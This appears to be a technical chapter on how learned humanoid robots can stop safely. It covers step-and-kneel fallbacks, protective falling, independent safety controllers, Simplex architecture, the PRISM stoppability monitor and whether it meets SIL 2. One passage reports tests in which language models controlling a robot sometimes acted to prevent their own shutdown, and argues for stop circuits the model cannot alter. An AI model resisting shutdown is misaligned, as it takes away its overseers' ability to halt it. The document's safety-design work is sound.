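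No single stop suits all three cases. The robot in mid-stride has to step, but a step could injure the toddler. Kneeling works in the aisle, but it can crush a hand under the tote or tip the robot off a stair. Standing under balance control comes closest to suiting all three, because the robot doesn't drop anything or fall on anyone, but it works only while the robot has battery power and working motors.

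### When the battery or a motor is the emergency

A robot that stands and waits during a low-battery emergency uses up the charge it needs to kneel. At 200 W it uses 12 kJ a minute, about three times the energy budgeted for kneeling in the table. It should therefore kneel while it still has plenty of charge, and the fallback controller should disable "hold this posture" once the charge drops below a set limit.

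After a sudden loss of power, the robot can kneel only if it has a second power source. Kneeling for three seconds at 1 kW takes 3 kJ, or 0.8 Wh, which a few hundred grams of supercapacitors (components that store little energy but release it quickly) could supply. The reserve would also have to power the computer and balance sensors, through wiring unaffected by the original fault. Weißhardt, Fröhlich and Feher say in *Safety for Humanoid Robots* that Positron, a commercial safety architecture, can actively stabilise a robot even when the power fails. This is a vendor's claim, so a buyer should ask which movements the robot can still complete and for how long.

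Spring-loaded brakes in the legs are another possibility, but they add weight and help only if the robot is already standing on both feet when they close. Even then, the robot is easy to knock over. If its centre of mass is 10 cm behind its toes, a forward push of about 54 newtons (roughly the force needed to hold up a 5.5 kg bag) at a height of 1.2 m will start to tip it.

A leg motor can fail even when the battery is full. If one knee loses torque, the other leg has to carry the robot's whole weight, and the robot has to shift its body sideways over that foot before the bad leg folds. If its feet are 20 cm apart, the body has to move 10 cm in a few tenths of a second. Trying to hold the original posture keeps loading a joint that can no longer support it.

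A robot may be able to steady itself against a wall within reach. In *First do not fall*, Anne, Dalin and colleagues (2022) trained a network to choose where a damaged humanoid should put its hand on the wall. In simulation, a 1.75 m, 100 kg TALOS robot avoided more than 75% of avoidable falls, and the method could also work on the real robot. In a home, though, someone may be standing between the robot and the wall.

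### How a robot learns to fall

When none of these options is available, a robot can still control how it lands. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two neural networks to do this on a G1. One detects unavoidable falls, and the other then takes over the joints.

To train the detector, the team simulated a walking robot and disturbed it with pushes, slips, trips, sensor noise, delays and incorrect physical properties, recording 81,920 sequences that ended in falls. It was hard to decide when each stumble could no longer be recovered from, so they labelled the first two-thirds of each recording as safe and a short period just before impact as falling, and left the uncertain part in between out of the training.

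The length of that final period controls how early the detector responds. At 0.2 s, it gave an average warning of 0.41 s and wrongly classified 0.06% of stable states as falls. At 0.4 s, the warning rose to 0.70 s and the error rate to 0.16%. The detector checks the robot 50 times a second, so even a 0.06% error rate would cause nearly two false alarms a minute if the errors were spread evenly. They are more likely to cluster around stumbles, and the detector raised no false alarms in the team's push tests on a real robot.

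The second network learned by trial and error in simulation. Training started with random poses and moved on to realistic falls, penalising excessive joint loads and high contact forces, especially on the head and hands. The robot learned to land on its legs and torso first, brace with its elbows, and turn its wrists to keep its hands away from the floor.

Such movements reduce the force mainly by making the impact last longer. If a 10 kg part of the body lands at 4 m/s and stops in 10 ms, the average force is 4,000 newtons. If it stops in 40 ms, the force is 1,000 newtons. Landing on several sturdy parts also spreads the load.

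### How much a controlled fall reduces the impact

Meng and colleagues tested their method in more than 5,000 simulated falls. The learned fall had an average peak contact force of 1,279 newtons, 68.3% lower than the 4,036 newtons when the robot kept trying to walk. It also reduced the peak force by 59% relative to damping, a mode in which the joints resist movement without holding a position, like a door closer. The comparison with damping is more informative because damping is a simple alternative that designers could use.

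On the real G1, the team measured impulse (force multiplied by time) over 100 ms. It fell by 22.1%, from 367.1 to 286.1 newton-seconds. This is consistent with the 68.3% reduction in force, since spreading an impact over time lowers its peak much more than its impulse, but it does not confirm that figure. The G1 also has only about half the mass of the example robot, and Meng and colleagues say their system is reliable only on flat or nearly flat ground.

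In *Robot Crash Course*, Strauch, Müller and colleagues (2025) at Disney Research let the user choose the pose in which a falling robot should end up, such as one from which it can easily stand. In 32,768 simulated trials with a two-legged robot 0.84 m tall and weighing 16.2 kg, the learned falls produced substantially lower average and peak forces than cutting the torque, damping the joints or freezing them. In a separate comparison, the worst 5% of falls put at least 3,322 newtons on the battery pack. Making the pack a priority during training lowered that threshold by 76%, to 811 newtons.

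The real robot survived falls into ten chosen poses without noticeable damage. That is encouraging, but the robot stores only about 67 J of gravitational potential energy when standing, assuming its centre of mass is at half its height, compared with 580 J for the example robot.

The alternatives that need no training also did poorly in a third study. Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a G1 after pushes and after leg-motor failures. Zero torque gave the worst results overall, and holding the default pose gave only slightly lower contact forces. The learned policy produced the lowest contact forces by bracing with bent arms and spreading the legs.

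Soft padding works without predicting a fall or drawing power. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) reports that a padded PM01 humanoid completed more than thirty consecutive falls without visible damage, in tests that included power loss. The padding reduced the area of the robot's surface under more than 10 megapascals of pressure by 79%, from 674.8 to 142.6 cm².

### When to give up on staying upright

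A robot that falls too readily can be more dangerous than one with no fall protection. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (Ju, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranks three behaviours: finish the movement, abandon it and land on the feet, or fall protectively. The robot switches to the next behaviour only when the current one looks likely to fail, and it can use the same ranking when an operator tells it to stop. In separate tests of the behaviours on a LimX Oli humanoid doing side flips, aborting left the robot standing in 17 of 19 trials, and the protective fall protected the head and hands in 12 of 16.

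The team's simulations of a G1 doing front flips under random disturbances show how much depends on the choice:

| Response when the flip seems likely to fail | Flips ending in a fall | Flips in which the head hit the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 37.9% | 27.7% |
| Always fall protectively | 40.4% | 2.0% |
| Always try to land on the feet | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| Choose between landing and falling | 26.1% | 1.6% |

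The option in the last row is best for the robot's head, but with a person nearby, a designer might prefer the third row, because a robot that stays on its feet cannot land on anyone. Walking is much gentler than a flip, so the percentages will not apply to it, but designers will probably still have to choose between protecting the robot and protecting people. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) applies a similar idea to stop commands in general. The robot attempts a stop only when two separate estimates both indicate that it is feasible, and otherwise falls with its joints damped.

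### Falling away from people

These fall-protection studies all measure damage to the robot, and none measures injury to a person nearby. A lower contact force might make a blow less harmful, but the protective movements can also make a blow more likely. Spread legs and braced arms cover more floor, and a robot that twists to protect its camera may twist towards a child.

To protect people from a falling robot, designers would have to give the fall controller people's positions and, during training, penalise any movement that lands on them. Prather and Keller propose testing whether a robot can fall in a predetermined direction after a disturbance. A small NAO humanoid has already changed the path of its fall to avoid injuring people in front of it, in earlier work cited in *A multilayer reactive system for robots interacting with children with autism*.

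This is difficult for a larger machine. Suppose a child 0.3 m wide is sitting 1 m in front of the example robot, whose body is 0.5 m wide. The robot must turn its fall by about 24 degrees to miss the child, or by about 53 degrees if the child is only 0.5 m away. If its arms are spread to a width of 1.2 m, it must turn its fall by about 49 degrees to miss even the child at 1 m.

It is much easier to change the direction of a fall at the start. When the robot leans forward 5 degrees, turning the fall by 24 degrees takes a sideways shift of about 3.5 cm. When the robot is 0.4 s from landing, roughly the warning time in *SafeFall*, the same turn takes a shift of about 18 cm. A detector that waits until a fall is certain therefore avoids false alarms but uses up the time needed to steer.

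## Keeping the stop independent of the learned controller

A robot's ability to step, kneel or fall well is no use if the stop command never reaches its joints. The learned controller usually runs on the robot's main computer, alongside the camera software and the network connection. If that computer also handled the stop button and then froze, the robot could keep walking after someone pressed the button.

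ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the emergency stop standard ISO 13850, requires the stop to be available at all times and requires that a person can decide to press the button without considering the consequences. Nobody near a walking robot should have to check whether it is in mid-stride before pressing, so the equipment behind the button has to handle a press at any point in the stride.

### From the button to the motors

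Suppose someone presses a red button on the example robot's back while the robot is walking. This forces open two separate switches in the button that normally let current through. If one sticks shut, the other still stops the robot. A cut wire also interrupts the current and stops the robot.

The current could still bypass an open switch if the two wires touched. Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards* makes the system's builder responsible for checking for this, because the company's emergency stop software does not. The document also tells builders to make the safety controller process the stop command in every cycle, ahead of all other commands.

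The safety controller is a dedicated, certified computer, separate from the main one. Safety controllers commonly have two processors that check each other. *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen et al., 2019) describes a motor drive design in which each processor reads its own sensor and can shut off the motor without the other. The safety controller's program can be very short because it only has to recognise a stop signal, start the fallback controller and make sure the power goes off at the end.

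Its commands then have to reach each joint's drive, the electronics that feed current to the motor. Separate safety wires to 20 joints would add weight and wear out as the joints bend, so a robot can instead send safety messages along the same cable as ordinary motor commands. FailSafe over EtherCAT, a safety protocol for the EtherCAT industrial network, works this way. Its designers assumed that the network might lose, delay, repeat, misdirect or corrupt any message, and put all the protection in the devices at either end, a method engineers call the black channel approach.

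Each message carries a sequence number, a connection identifier and, for every two bytes of safety data, a checksum, which is a short number calculated from the data. The receiving device repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. According to EtherCAT Technology Group's *Safety over EtherCAT Overview* (2019), this keeps the rate of dangerous failures below one per billion hours, even if one bit in a hundred arrives wrong.

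Checksums do not help if messages stop arriving, so the devices also use a heartbeat, a regular exchange of messages showing that both ends still work. Each device runs a watchdog timer, which restarts whenever a valid message arrives. If the timer runs out, the device switches to its safe state. The drives can therefore keep moving only while valid messages arrive, and a broken cable puts them in their safe state even if it blocks a stop command.

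Control Engineering's *Black-channel approach to functional safety* gives 100 ms as a typical watchdog time, and the example robot walks 10 cm in that time. Designers can choose a shorter time, since some robots use the protocol in control loops that run 8,000 times a second, according to EtherCAT Technology Group's *Safety over EtherCAT (FSoE)*. But if the watchdog time is very short, even brief, harmless interruptions will stop the robot.

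On a fixed arm, the drives could now cut the power. On the example robot, the safety controller first switches the joints from the learned controller to the fallback controller, which makes the robot take a step and kneel. The drives remove the torque only after the robot has knelt. An electric motor of this kind turns because transistors switch its current in a complicated pattern, and a blocking circuit can keep that pattern from reaching the transistors. Werner and colleagues explain that the drive's processor can then keep generating the pattern without affecting the motor.

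The blocking circuit can also have two independent halves, one for the upper transistors and one for the lower. Current has to pass through both groups, so blocking either one is enough to remove torque. A simpler drive that relies on its own processor to stop the switching pattern has only one channel and reaches PL b at most, two grades below PL d. Removing torque does not hold a joint still, so any brakes close at the same time.

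### When a link breaks

The table shows how a well-designed version of the example robot could respond to a failure at each point.

| What fails | How the robot detects it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Button wire | The current stops | The fallback controller runs, as after a press |
| One of the button's switches sticks shut | The two switches disagree when someone presses the button | The other switch triggers the stop, and the robot will not restart until someone repairs the button |
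| Main computer | Its heartbeat stops | The fallback controller takes over on separate hardware |
| Safety controller | Its processors disagree or its messages stop | The drives' watchdogs run out and trigger a stop |
| Fallback controller | Its heartbeat stops | If a stop is under way, the drives remove torque and the robot may fall |
| Cable to the joints | The drives' watchdogs run out | Each drive has to act alone, and the robot probably falls |
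| One torque-blocking circuit | A feedback signal or regular test reveals it | The other circuit still works |
| Leg brake | The joint moves after the power goes off | The robot sags unless its posture stands unaided |

A cut cable is especially hard to handle because the fallback controller's commands may use the same cable as the safety messages. The watchdogs detect the break, but no balancing commands can reach the drives. The drives can let the joints go limp, resist movement or hold their last angles, but none of these keeps a walking robot upright. A second cable on a different route would help, but it would add weight and more wires that can wear out.

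A blocking circuit can fail without anyone noticing, because the robot seldom needs it. Werner and colleagues cite a standard for motor drives that allows up to a year between tests of a two-channel circuit at PL d if more frequent testing would disrupt the machine's work. The machine must automatically prompt for the test and must not run if the test is overdue.

Choosing when to remove torque is also difficult. In the simplest Category 1 stop, the safety controller removes torque after a fixed delay, without checking whether the robot is stopping. Werner and colleagues warn that the motor could accelerate during this delay. The example robot needs about 1.1 s to step and another 2 to 4 s to kneel. A three-second delay could remove torque halfway through kneeling, while a six-second delay could let a faulty robot walk another 6 m.

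Another version checks that the motor is slowing as planned and cuts the torque if it is not. Werner and colleagues call this essential for a sugar centrifuge, whose drum can weigh tons and break loose. A walking robot's joints, however, must speed up to take a recovery step, so checking each motor for steady slowing would cut the torque during stops that are going well. The safety controller would have to monitor the whole body, for example its lean and forward speed. The designer must also decide when letting the robot fall is better than leaving the power on.

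### How Digit's safety controller moved on board

Agility Robotics learned about lost connections from Digit, its walking warehouse robot. The company's *Built for the Real World* says that safety was far from a priority when the robots were only for its research team. By Digit's third generation, the only safety function of this kind was a remote emergency stop, which depended on a person noticing the danger and pressing the button in time.

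Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot. If Digit lost communication with the controller, it fell, a risk that Agility had not previously accounted for. Agility does not explain why, but Digit was probably following the usual rule for machinery, that a machine without a valid safety signal loses its power. When a conveyor belt loses power, some production is lost. If Digit's connection had dropped once per shift, a robot working 250 shifts a year would have fallen 250 times.

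Agility later put the safety controller inside Digit. The new controller can intervene if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. The company also added a Category 1 stop, a controlled stop that Digit also uses when it loses communication with the outside.

The Robot Report's *Agility Robotics shows off latest advances for Digit humanoid* (2025) reports that the safety controller's functions meet PL d and that Digit uses FailSafe over EtherCAT. Agility Robotics says the upgrade also added two stop buttons, one on the robot's body and one on a wireless control pendant.

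These features were unusual at the time. At the trade show that Tech Briefs covered, Agility's Melonee Wise said the humanoid industry lacked even a basic red-button stop. Agility had recently announced one for Digit, so the comparison favored its own product.

In its account, Agility does not say how often a Category 1 stop leaves Digit standing. The company concluded that the upgrades could not guarantee people's safety, and it kept every Digit in the field behind physical barriers. In September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit's successor, Digit 5, which is meant to work near people without barriers and uses onboard AI to detect them.

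### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

Digit's safety controller follows a pattern called the Simplex architecture. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating safety-critical engineering work, traces it to a 2001 article by Sha. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes the pattern's three parts for a mobile robot. A high-performance controller does the work and may be too complex to verify. A high-assurance controller can keep the robot safe, though the robot may move more slowly or clumsily. A decision module switches to the high-assurance controller when the high-performance controller's actions may lead to danger.

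The pattern is attractive because engineers only have to verify the fallback and the decision module, which can be much smaller than the complex controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adopts it for systems with learned parts because testing and verification before deployment cannot anticipate every situation such a system will meet.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up. Engineers can analyse one fixed manoeuvre thoroughly, and the air above an aircraft is usually empty.

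The simple fallback controller limits the complex main controller, which can operate freely only in states from which engineers have shown that the fallback can recover. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, enlarged this range of states for mobile robots by choosing between several fallbacks according to the situation. Their system stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults, and it also protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation.

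The example robot needs a step of about 0.59 m to stop mid-stride from 1 m/s, and that length grows in proportion to walking speed. If engineers have verified the fallback controller only for steps of up to 0.4 m, the robot must walk no faster than about 0.68 m/s. This limit would make the warehouse robot almost a third slower, even if its learned controller could walk safely at 1 m/s all day.

Designers also have to decide when the learned controller gets control back. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, note that in the traditional design the fallback keeps control forever once it takes over. They added a way to return control to a neural network and to retrain it after it proposes an unsafe action. An automatic return suits protective stops, but after an emergency stop a person must first reset the robot, and under ISO 13850 the reset itself must not start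 it moving.

### When the fallback is complex too

A wheeled cart's fallback can simply apply the brakes, but the example robot's fallback has to estimate the robot's lean, choose a foothold, swing a leg to it and coordinate about 20 joints, all within a few tenths of a second. A program that can do this is hard to verify, and it may itself be a neural network, in which case one neural network overrides another. Sun and colleagues trained the fallback for their Unitree G1 and assumed that it had a high success rate as long as contact with the surroundings was not complicated.

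If the fallback is also a learned network, running it on a separate computer still protects against a crash of the main one, but not against mistakes that both networks share. If both trained in a simulator whose floors had too much grip, both may slip on the same wet tile. *GURU* notes a similar problem in nuclear plants, where a software fault affects every identical copy and engineers respond by using different designs. Two copies of one balance network would therefore add little protection against a bad response. Even two different designs may depend on the same balance sensors, battery and leg motors.

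Balance is also likely to fail far more often than the electronics. Suppose the robot makes 20 protective stops a shift for 250 shifts a year. A fallback controller that succeeds 99.9% of the time would still fail five times a year. A safety controller that only just meets PL d would have a dangerous failure about once in 500 years at 2,000 hours a year, so moving from PL d to PL e would barely change how often this robot falls.

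Designers can reduce their dependence on a complex fallback in several ways, but each has a cost.

| Design choice | What engineers can show | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power without a fallback | The motors reliably lose torque | A walking robot falls |
| Write the fallback by hand | It works within stated limits on speed, load and slope | The learned controller must stay within those limits |
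| Train a separate neural network | It succeeds in a measured share of tests | Failures are hard to predict, and it may share the main controller's mistakes |
| Check each planned stop before relying on it | The stop is safe if the prediction is right | It needs fast computing and an accurate model of the robot and floor |
| Use a body that is stable without power | It stays up under known loads and slopes | It may be wider or unable to climb stairs |
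| Keep people behind barriers | A fall cannot reach anyone outside them | They take up floor space and are impractical in most homes |

Checking each stop lets designers use a fallback they have not verified in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that such checks can keep a system safe. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the checks prevented collisions.

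The method is harder to apply to a walking robot than to an aircraft. Engineers have good equations for an aircraft's path over the next few seconds, but they cannot be sure that a robot's foot will grip until it lands. If the model assumes a dry floor and the floor is wet, a stop that passes the check may still make the robot fall.

For a warehouse, the best starting point looks like a handwritten fallback with a speed limit, with barriers kept in place until there is good evidence that it works. Engineers can at least state the limits within which the fallback should succeed, and a supervisor can keep the floor and loads within them. In a home, nobody can enforce such limits, so a body that stays upright without power is much easier to justify than a learned fallback that scores well in tests.

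### Keeping the stop out of the model's reach

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes tests in which language models controlling a robot sometimes acted to prevent their own shutdown. The stop must therefore work without the model's cooperation, and its signal must not pass through software that the model can change. This design also protects against more ordinary problems, such as a faulty update or an overloaded main computer.

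Designers can check that the stop is independent by tracing the chain from the button to the motors and asking what the main computer could alter, delay or switch off at each point. The fallback's program and settings, and the switch that selects which controller controls the joints, need the same protection as the safety controller. Putting the fallback on a second computer achieves very little if the main computer still has to pass on its commands.

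The black channel needs particular care because an ordinary control computer may route the safety messages, according to the EtherCAT Technology Group's overview. If that computer loses or accidentally corrupts them, the watchdogs time out and the robot stops. Control Engineering says that the devices would also detect intentional tampering, but this seems too strong because checksums and sequence numbers are not secret. They guard against accidents much better than against software designed to imitate a valid message. A direct connection from the safety controller to the drives' torque-blocking circuits avoids this weakness but requires extra wiring through the joints.

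Safety settings need protection as well as messages. The safety controller can send each drive its watchdog time when the robot starts up, and anyone able to change that value from 100 ms to ten seconds could delay a stop without touching the button or the cable. The main computer should have no way to edit such values or to reset an emergency stop. Letting it request a stop is safe, because a mistaken request usually only wastes time.

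Even with an independent stop, the learned controller can put the robot in a position from which no fallback can recover. For example, the robot might lean out over a staircase while holding a heavy tote. If someone presses the stop button at that moment, the robot will fall even if every part of the stop system works correctly.

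## Checking whether a stop would succeed right now

The robot leaning over the staircase can already no longer stop safely when someone presses the stop button. If its safety controller could detect that a safe stop was about to become impossible, it could keep the robot from leaning out so far. Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens use the term "safe-stoppability" for whether a robot could stop safely from its current state. They trained a neural network, the monitor, to estimate this for a Unitree G1 as the robot works.

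Whether a robot can stop safely depends on its fallback controller as well as its posture, so engineers who change the fallback controller have to retrain the monitor.

### The probability of a safe stop

Let *s* be the robot's state when the stop begins, including its joint angles, speeds, lean and position in the room. Its safe-stoppability *V*(*s*) is the probability that the fallback controller brings the robot to a minimum-risk condition within a time limit, without a fall, a forbidden collision or an overextended joint on the way. In symbols:

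*V*(*s*) = Pr[ *x*(*T*) ∈ *M* for some *T* ≤ *L*, and *x*(*t*) ∈ *S* for all *t* from 0 to *T*, given *x*(0) = *s* ]

Here *x*(*t*) is the robot's state *t* seconds after the trigger, *L* is the time limit, *M* is the set of minimum-risk states and *S* is the set of safe states. The stop must meet both conditions, so it fails if the robot hits a shelf and then stands still, or if the robot stays upright but is still stumbling at the time limit.

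The designer then chooses a threshold, α, and counts a state as safe-stoppable if *V*(*s*) is at least α. Suppose the example robot stops safely in 970 of 1,000 simulated stops from the same point in its stride, with small differences in floor grip and delay. Its safe-stoppability there is about 0.97, which meets a threshold of 0.95 but not one of 0.99.

### How PRISM trains the monitor

Nobody can calculate *V* exactly for a robot with 29 joints, and measuring it on a real one would mean letting the robot fall over and over again. Sun and colleagues' method, PRISM (Proactive Refinement of Importance-sampled Stoppability Monitors), does the falling in simulation:

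1. The robot performs its normal task while a computer records its state. The simulation experiments began with three runs.
2. A simulator places a virtual robot in one of the recorded states. Nobody can reset a real robot to the middle of a stride.
3. The simulator triggers the fallback controller and continues until the robot reaches the minimum-risk condition, fails or runs out of time.
4. The computer labels the original state 1 if the stop succeeded and 0 if it did not.
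5. A neural network trains on the labelled states until it can predict the label from the state.
6. The computer finds where the network's errors are largest, using a separate set of labelled states. It then adds three new runs, samples them more densely in those regions, and repeats the process from step 2.

A network trained on labels of 0 and 1 can still learn a probability. If 97 of 100 nearly identical states are labelled 1, predicting 0.97 minimises the training penalty. In the G1's task, however, repeating a stop seldom changed the result, because most failures were arm collisions, so the team simulated only one stop per state.

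Step 6 exists because the network learns very little from most states. Sampling three times as often along the same runs raised the number of labelled states from 2,624 to 7,864, but the share of unsafe states the network recognised rose only from 82.5% to 84.6%.

### Results in simulation

A monitor can miss a danger by classifying an unsafe state as safe, or raise a false alarm by classifying a safe state as unsafe. The table compares PRISM with uniform sampling, which takes states at equal intervals along each run.

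| Sampling | Task runs | Labelled states | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 3 | 715 | 70.0% | 93.8% |
| PRISM | 30 | 4,332 | 73.5% | 93.2% |
| PRISM | 54 | 7,339 | 87.9% | 94.3% |
| Uniform | 30 | 7,212 | 78.3% | 96.4% |
| Uniform | 54 | 12,564 | 89.2% | 94.8% |

With about the same number of labelled states, PRISM recognised 87.9% of unsafe states and uniform sampling recognised 78.3%. But PRISM's states came from 54 runs and uniform sampling's from only 30, so some of the improvement may be due to the greater variety of runs. When both methods used 30 runs, PRISM did worse, though with 40% fewer labels. When both used 54 runs, they performed nearly equally, and PRISM again used about 40% fewer labels.

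PRISM saves simulation time, but the table does not show that it produces a better monitor. Its advantage might be larger where failed stops are rare. In this task more than a quarter of the states were unsafe, so uniform sampling also found plenty of them. For a safety function, a designer who has enough computing time might as well label every state.

Changes to the simulated robot's joint damping and motor strength left the monitor's accuracy on unsafe states within a percentage point of the original 88.8%. High floor friction cut it to 74.7%, because falls caused by the extra grip were largely missing from the training data. High friction also made more states unsafe. Together, these effects raised the number of unsafe states the monitor missed from about 34 to 93 per 1,000 states.

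A warehouse manager can keep the floor much the same from day to day, but a household robot may walk from a polished floor onto a rubber bath mat in two steps.

### Results on the real robot

For the hardware experiments, Sun and colleagues recorded 40 runs of a real G1. An augmented-reality headset overlaid a virtual workplace on the real scene, so the robot could collide with simulated equipment without touching anything real. On five runs held out from training, the monitor correctly classified 94.1% of unsafe states and 70.0% of safe ones.

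Suppose it checks 1,000 states, of which 35.3% are unsafe, as in its training data:

| | Monitor: unsafe | Monitor: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop would fail | 332 | 21 | 353 |
| Stop would succeed | 194 | 453 | 647 |

The monitor misses about 21 dangers and raises about 194 false alarms. It classifies more than half of all states as unsafe, and about 4% of the states it classifies as safe are unsafe. A monitor trained by uniform sampling on the same number of runs would miss about 24 dangers and raise about 147 false alarms. PRISM would therefore catch about three more dangers but raise about 47 more false alarms.

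Sun and colleagues prefer the more cautious monitor because a missed danger can destroy the robot, while a false alarm only interrupts it. This is reasonable up to a point, but people tend to ignore or switch off an alarm that is wrong more than a third of the time.

The 94.1% measures how well the monitor predicts the simulator's results for states that a real robot visited. The team replayed the recorded states in the simulator and used its results as the correct answers, rather than triggering the fallback on the real robot in each state. If the simulator is wrong about how a real foot grips the floor, the monitor can match the simulator's results and still be wrong about the real robot.

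Five runs are also a small test, even if they contain many states, because states a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical. Each run has one pick-up and one put-down, so the test covers about ten risky episodes. The average does not show whether the misses were scattered or whether the monitor was late for the start of every risky movement.

### What to do when the monitor raises an alarm

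Under the paper's rule, the robot starts a stop whenever its estimated safe-stoppability drops below α. A low value means the stop will probably fail, so the rule works only if the monitor reacts right at the boundary, while the chance of success is still close to α.

Stopping at the first sign of danger would also keep the G1 from doing its job. Reaching for the object is itself risky, so the robot might never pick anything up. A better rule would let the robot begin a risky movement only when nobody is close by, and limit how long the movement lasts.

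According to CMU Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits*, the researchers currently use PRISM to alert human operators. Yifan Sun, who led the project, expects that robots could later use it themselves to avoid risky states or spend less time in them. An alert may help an operator keep a visitor away while the robot is unloading a cart, but it can't help once the robot is falling. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, warns that an alert alone does not establish safety. It recommends a ladder of fallbacks, in which the robot chooses a response that does not rely on whatever has failed.

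Sun and colleagues suggest two further uses: improving the fallback where its failures cluster, and adding a recovery controller that first brings the robot back to a state from which it can stop. On the G1, the controller might withdraw the hand from the cart before lowering the arm. Since arm collisions caused most of the failures, either change would probably reduce the danger more than a slightly more accurate monitor would.

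### A threshold that works backwards

By the definition above, raising α makes the monitor stricter. It should classify more states as unsafe, catching more dangers and raising more false alarms. In the paper's simulation results, the opposite happens:

| Threshold α | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 99.38% | 62.05% |
| 0.51 | 96.46% | 88.32% |
| 0.55 | 89.14% | 96.82% |
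| 0.57 | 81.52% | 98.86% |

The network's output in these experiments was probably a danger score, with high values meaning unsafe. A graph in the paper also uses that convention. The error would be easy to correct, but an engineer who followed the written definition and raised α from 0.47 to 0.57 for extra safety would increase missed dangers from 0.6% to 18.5%.

The scores also do not look like true probabilities. Repeated stops in this task nearly always had the same result, so most true probabilities should be close to 0 or 1, but more than a third of the safe states scored between 0.47 and 0.57. Designers would therefore have to choose the threshold by testing, and test again whenever they retrain the network.

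### Does 99% detection satisfy SIL 2?

Sun and colleagues argue that their monitor can satisfy SIL 2 because, at its most cautious setting, it recognises over 99% of unsafe states. Their table gives 99.38% (the text gives 99.73%), which means the monitor misses 0.62% of unsafe states.

SIL 2 has two numerical definitions, depending on how often the safety function has to act. In the textbook chapter *Functional Safety*, Lundteigen (2026) sets the dividing line at once a year. If the function has to act at least that often, SIL 2 requires fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. If it has to act less often, SIL 2 requires the probability of failure on each demand to be less than 10⁻².

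The warehouse robot in the previous section made 20 protective stops in a shift. If 35% of them come when the robot is in an unsafe state, as in the G1's task, an eight-hour shift contains about seven such cases, or roughly one an hour. The failure rate is then:

1 demand per hour × 0.0062 failures per demand = 6.2 × 10⁻³ failures per hour

This is 6,200 times the SIL 2 limit, or one missed danger every 161 hours (about 20 shifts). At the same miss rate, the robot would meet the limit only if it needed the monitor no more than once every 6,200 hours, or about three years of single-shift work.

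The claim probably comes from the low-demand definition. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a training presentation from an industry group, equates SIL 2 in that mode with reducing risk by a factor of more than 100 and up to 1,000. A function that fails in 0.62% of demands reduces risk by a factor of 161, within that range. With one demand a year, it would fail about once in 161 years. This may suit a shut-off valve in a chemical plant, but a working humanoid needs its monitor far more often than once a year.

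Even if a robot needed the monitor less than once a year, the monitor's accuracy alone would not establish SIL 2, because the 0.01 limit on failure probability applies to the whole safety function, from the sensors to the motors. In the 61508 Association's example, a shut-off system has a total failure probability of 0.00129, of which the valves contribute 0.00105. More cautious assumptions about shared faults and imperfect testing raise the total to 0.00339. If a robot's monitor accounts for 0.0062 of the permitted 0.01, only 0.0038 is left for the balance sensors, the fallback controller and the leg motors. A fallback that fails once in 200 stops (0.005) would exceed that.

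The monitor's errors also occur in particular states rather than at random. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) models the misses of an image-recognition network for emergency braking as chance events, but notes that the network is deterministic. Suppose the missed 0.62% of states all involve reaching for the left end of the bottom shelf. The robot would then encounter no misses unless it reached there, but could encounter one on every trip if it restocked that shelf all day.

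Lundteigen adds that failure rates leave out some kinds of failure, which is partly why SIL also sets requirements for design and development. The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit AI in safety functions. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that following the standard's software rules more strictly would not solve the problem, because the design of a learned model determines how it learns but not what it learns. ISO/IEC committees are drafting a specification for AI in functional safety, and the comment period for the part containing worked examples closed in April 2026.

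Railway engineers face the same gap. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the usual accuracy target for AI models at 80–99%, well short of what the SIL scale requires, and says this is why railways do not use AI to detect obstacles on the track.

Three of the paper's Siemens co-authors have since taken a more cautious position in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026). They say that a safe-stoppability monitor can reduce the remaining risk but does not by itself provide the failure-rate evidence that certification requires. They compare a G1 with a conventional machine whose two power switches together have about 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. On the G1, the balance controller replaces those switches, and nobody has established its failure rate.

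Ding and colleagues also interrupted communication with the G1 in 12 trials. Each time, the robot came to a stable standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 s. This result is encouraging, but with only 12 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 22% (at 95% confidence).

### Reachability analysis

The formula for safe-stoppability comes from reachability analysis, a branch of control theory for calculating which states a system can reach. In the exact form, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a computer starts from the failed states and works backwards. It adds every state from which failure is unavoidable in the next instant, then every state that leads unavoidably to those, and so on until there are no more to add. If the model of the robot is right and disturbances stay within the assumed limits, the robot can avoid failure from any remaining state.

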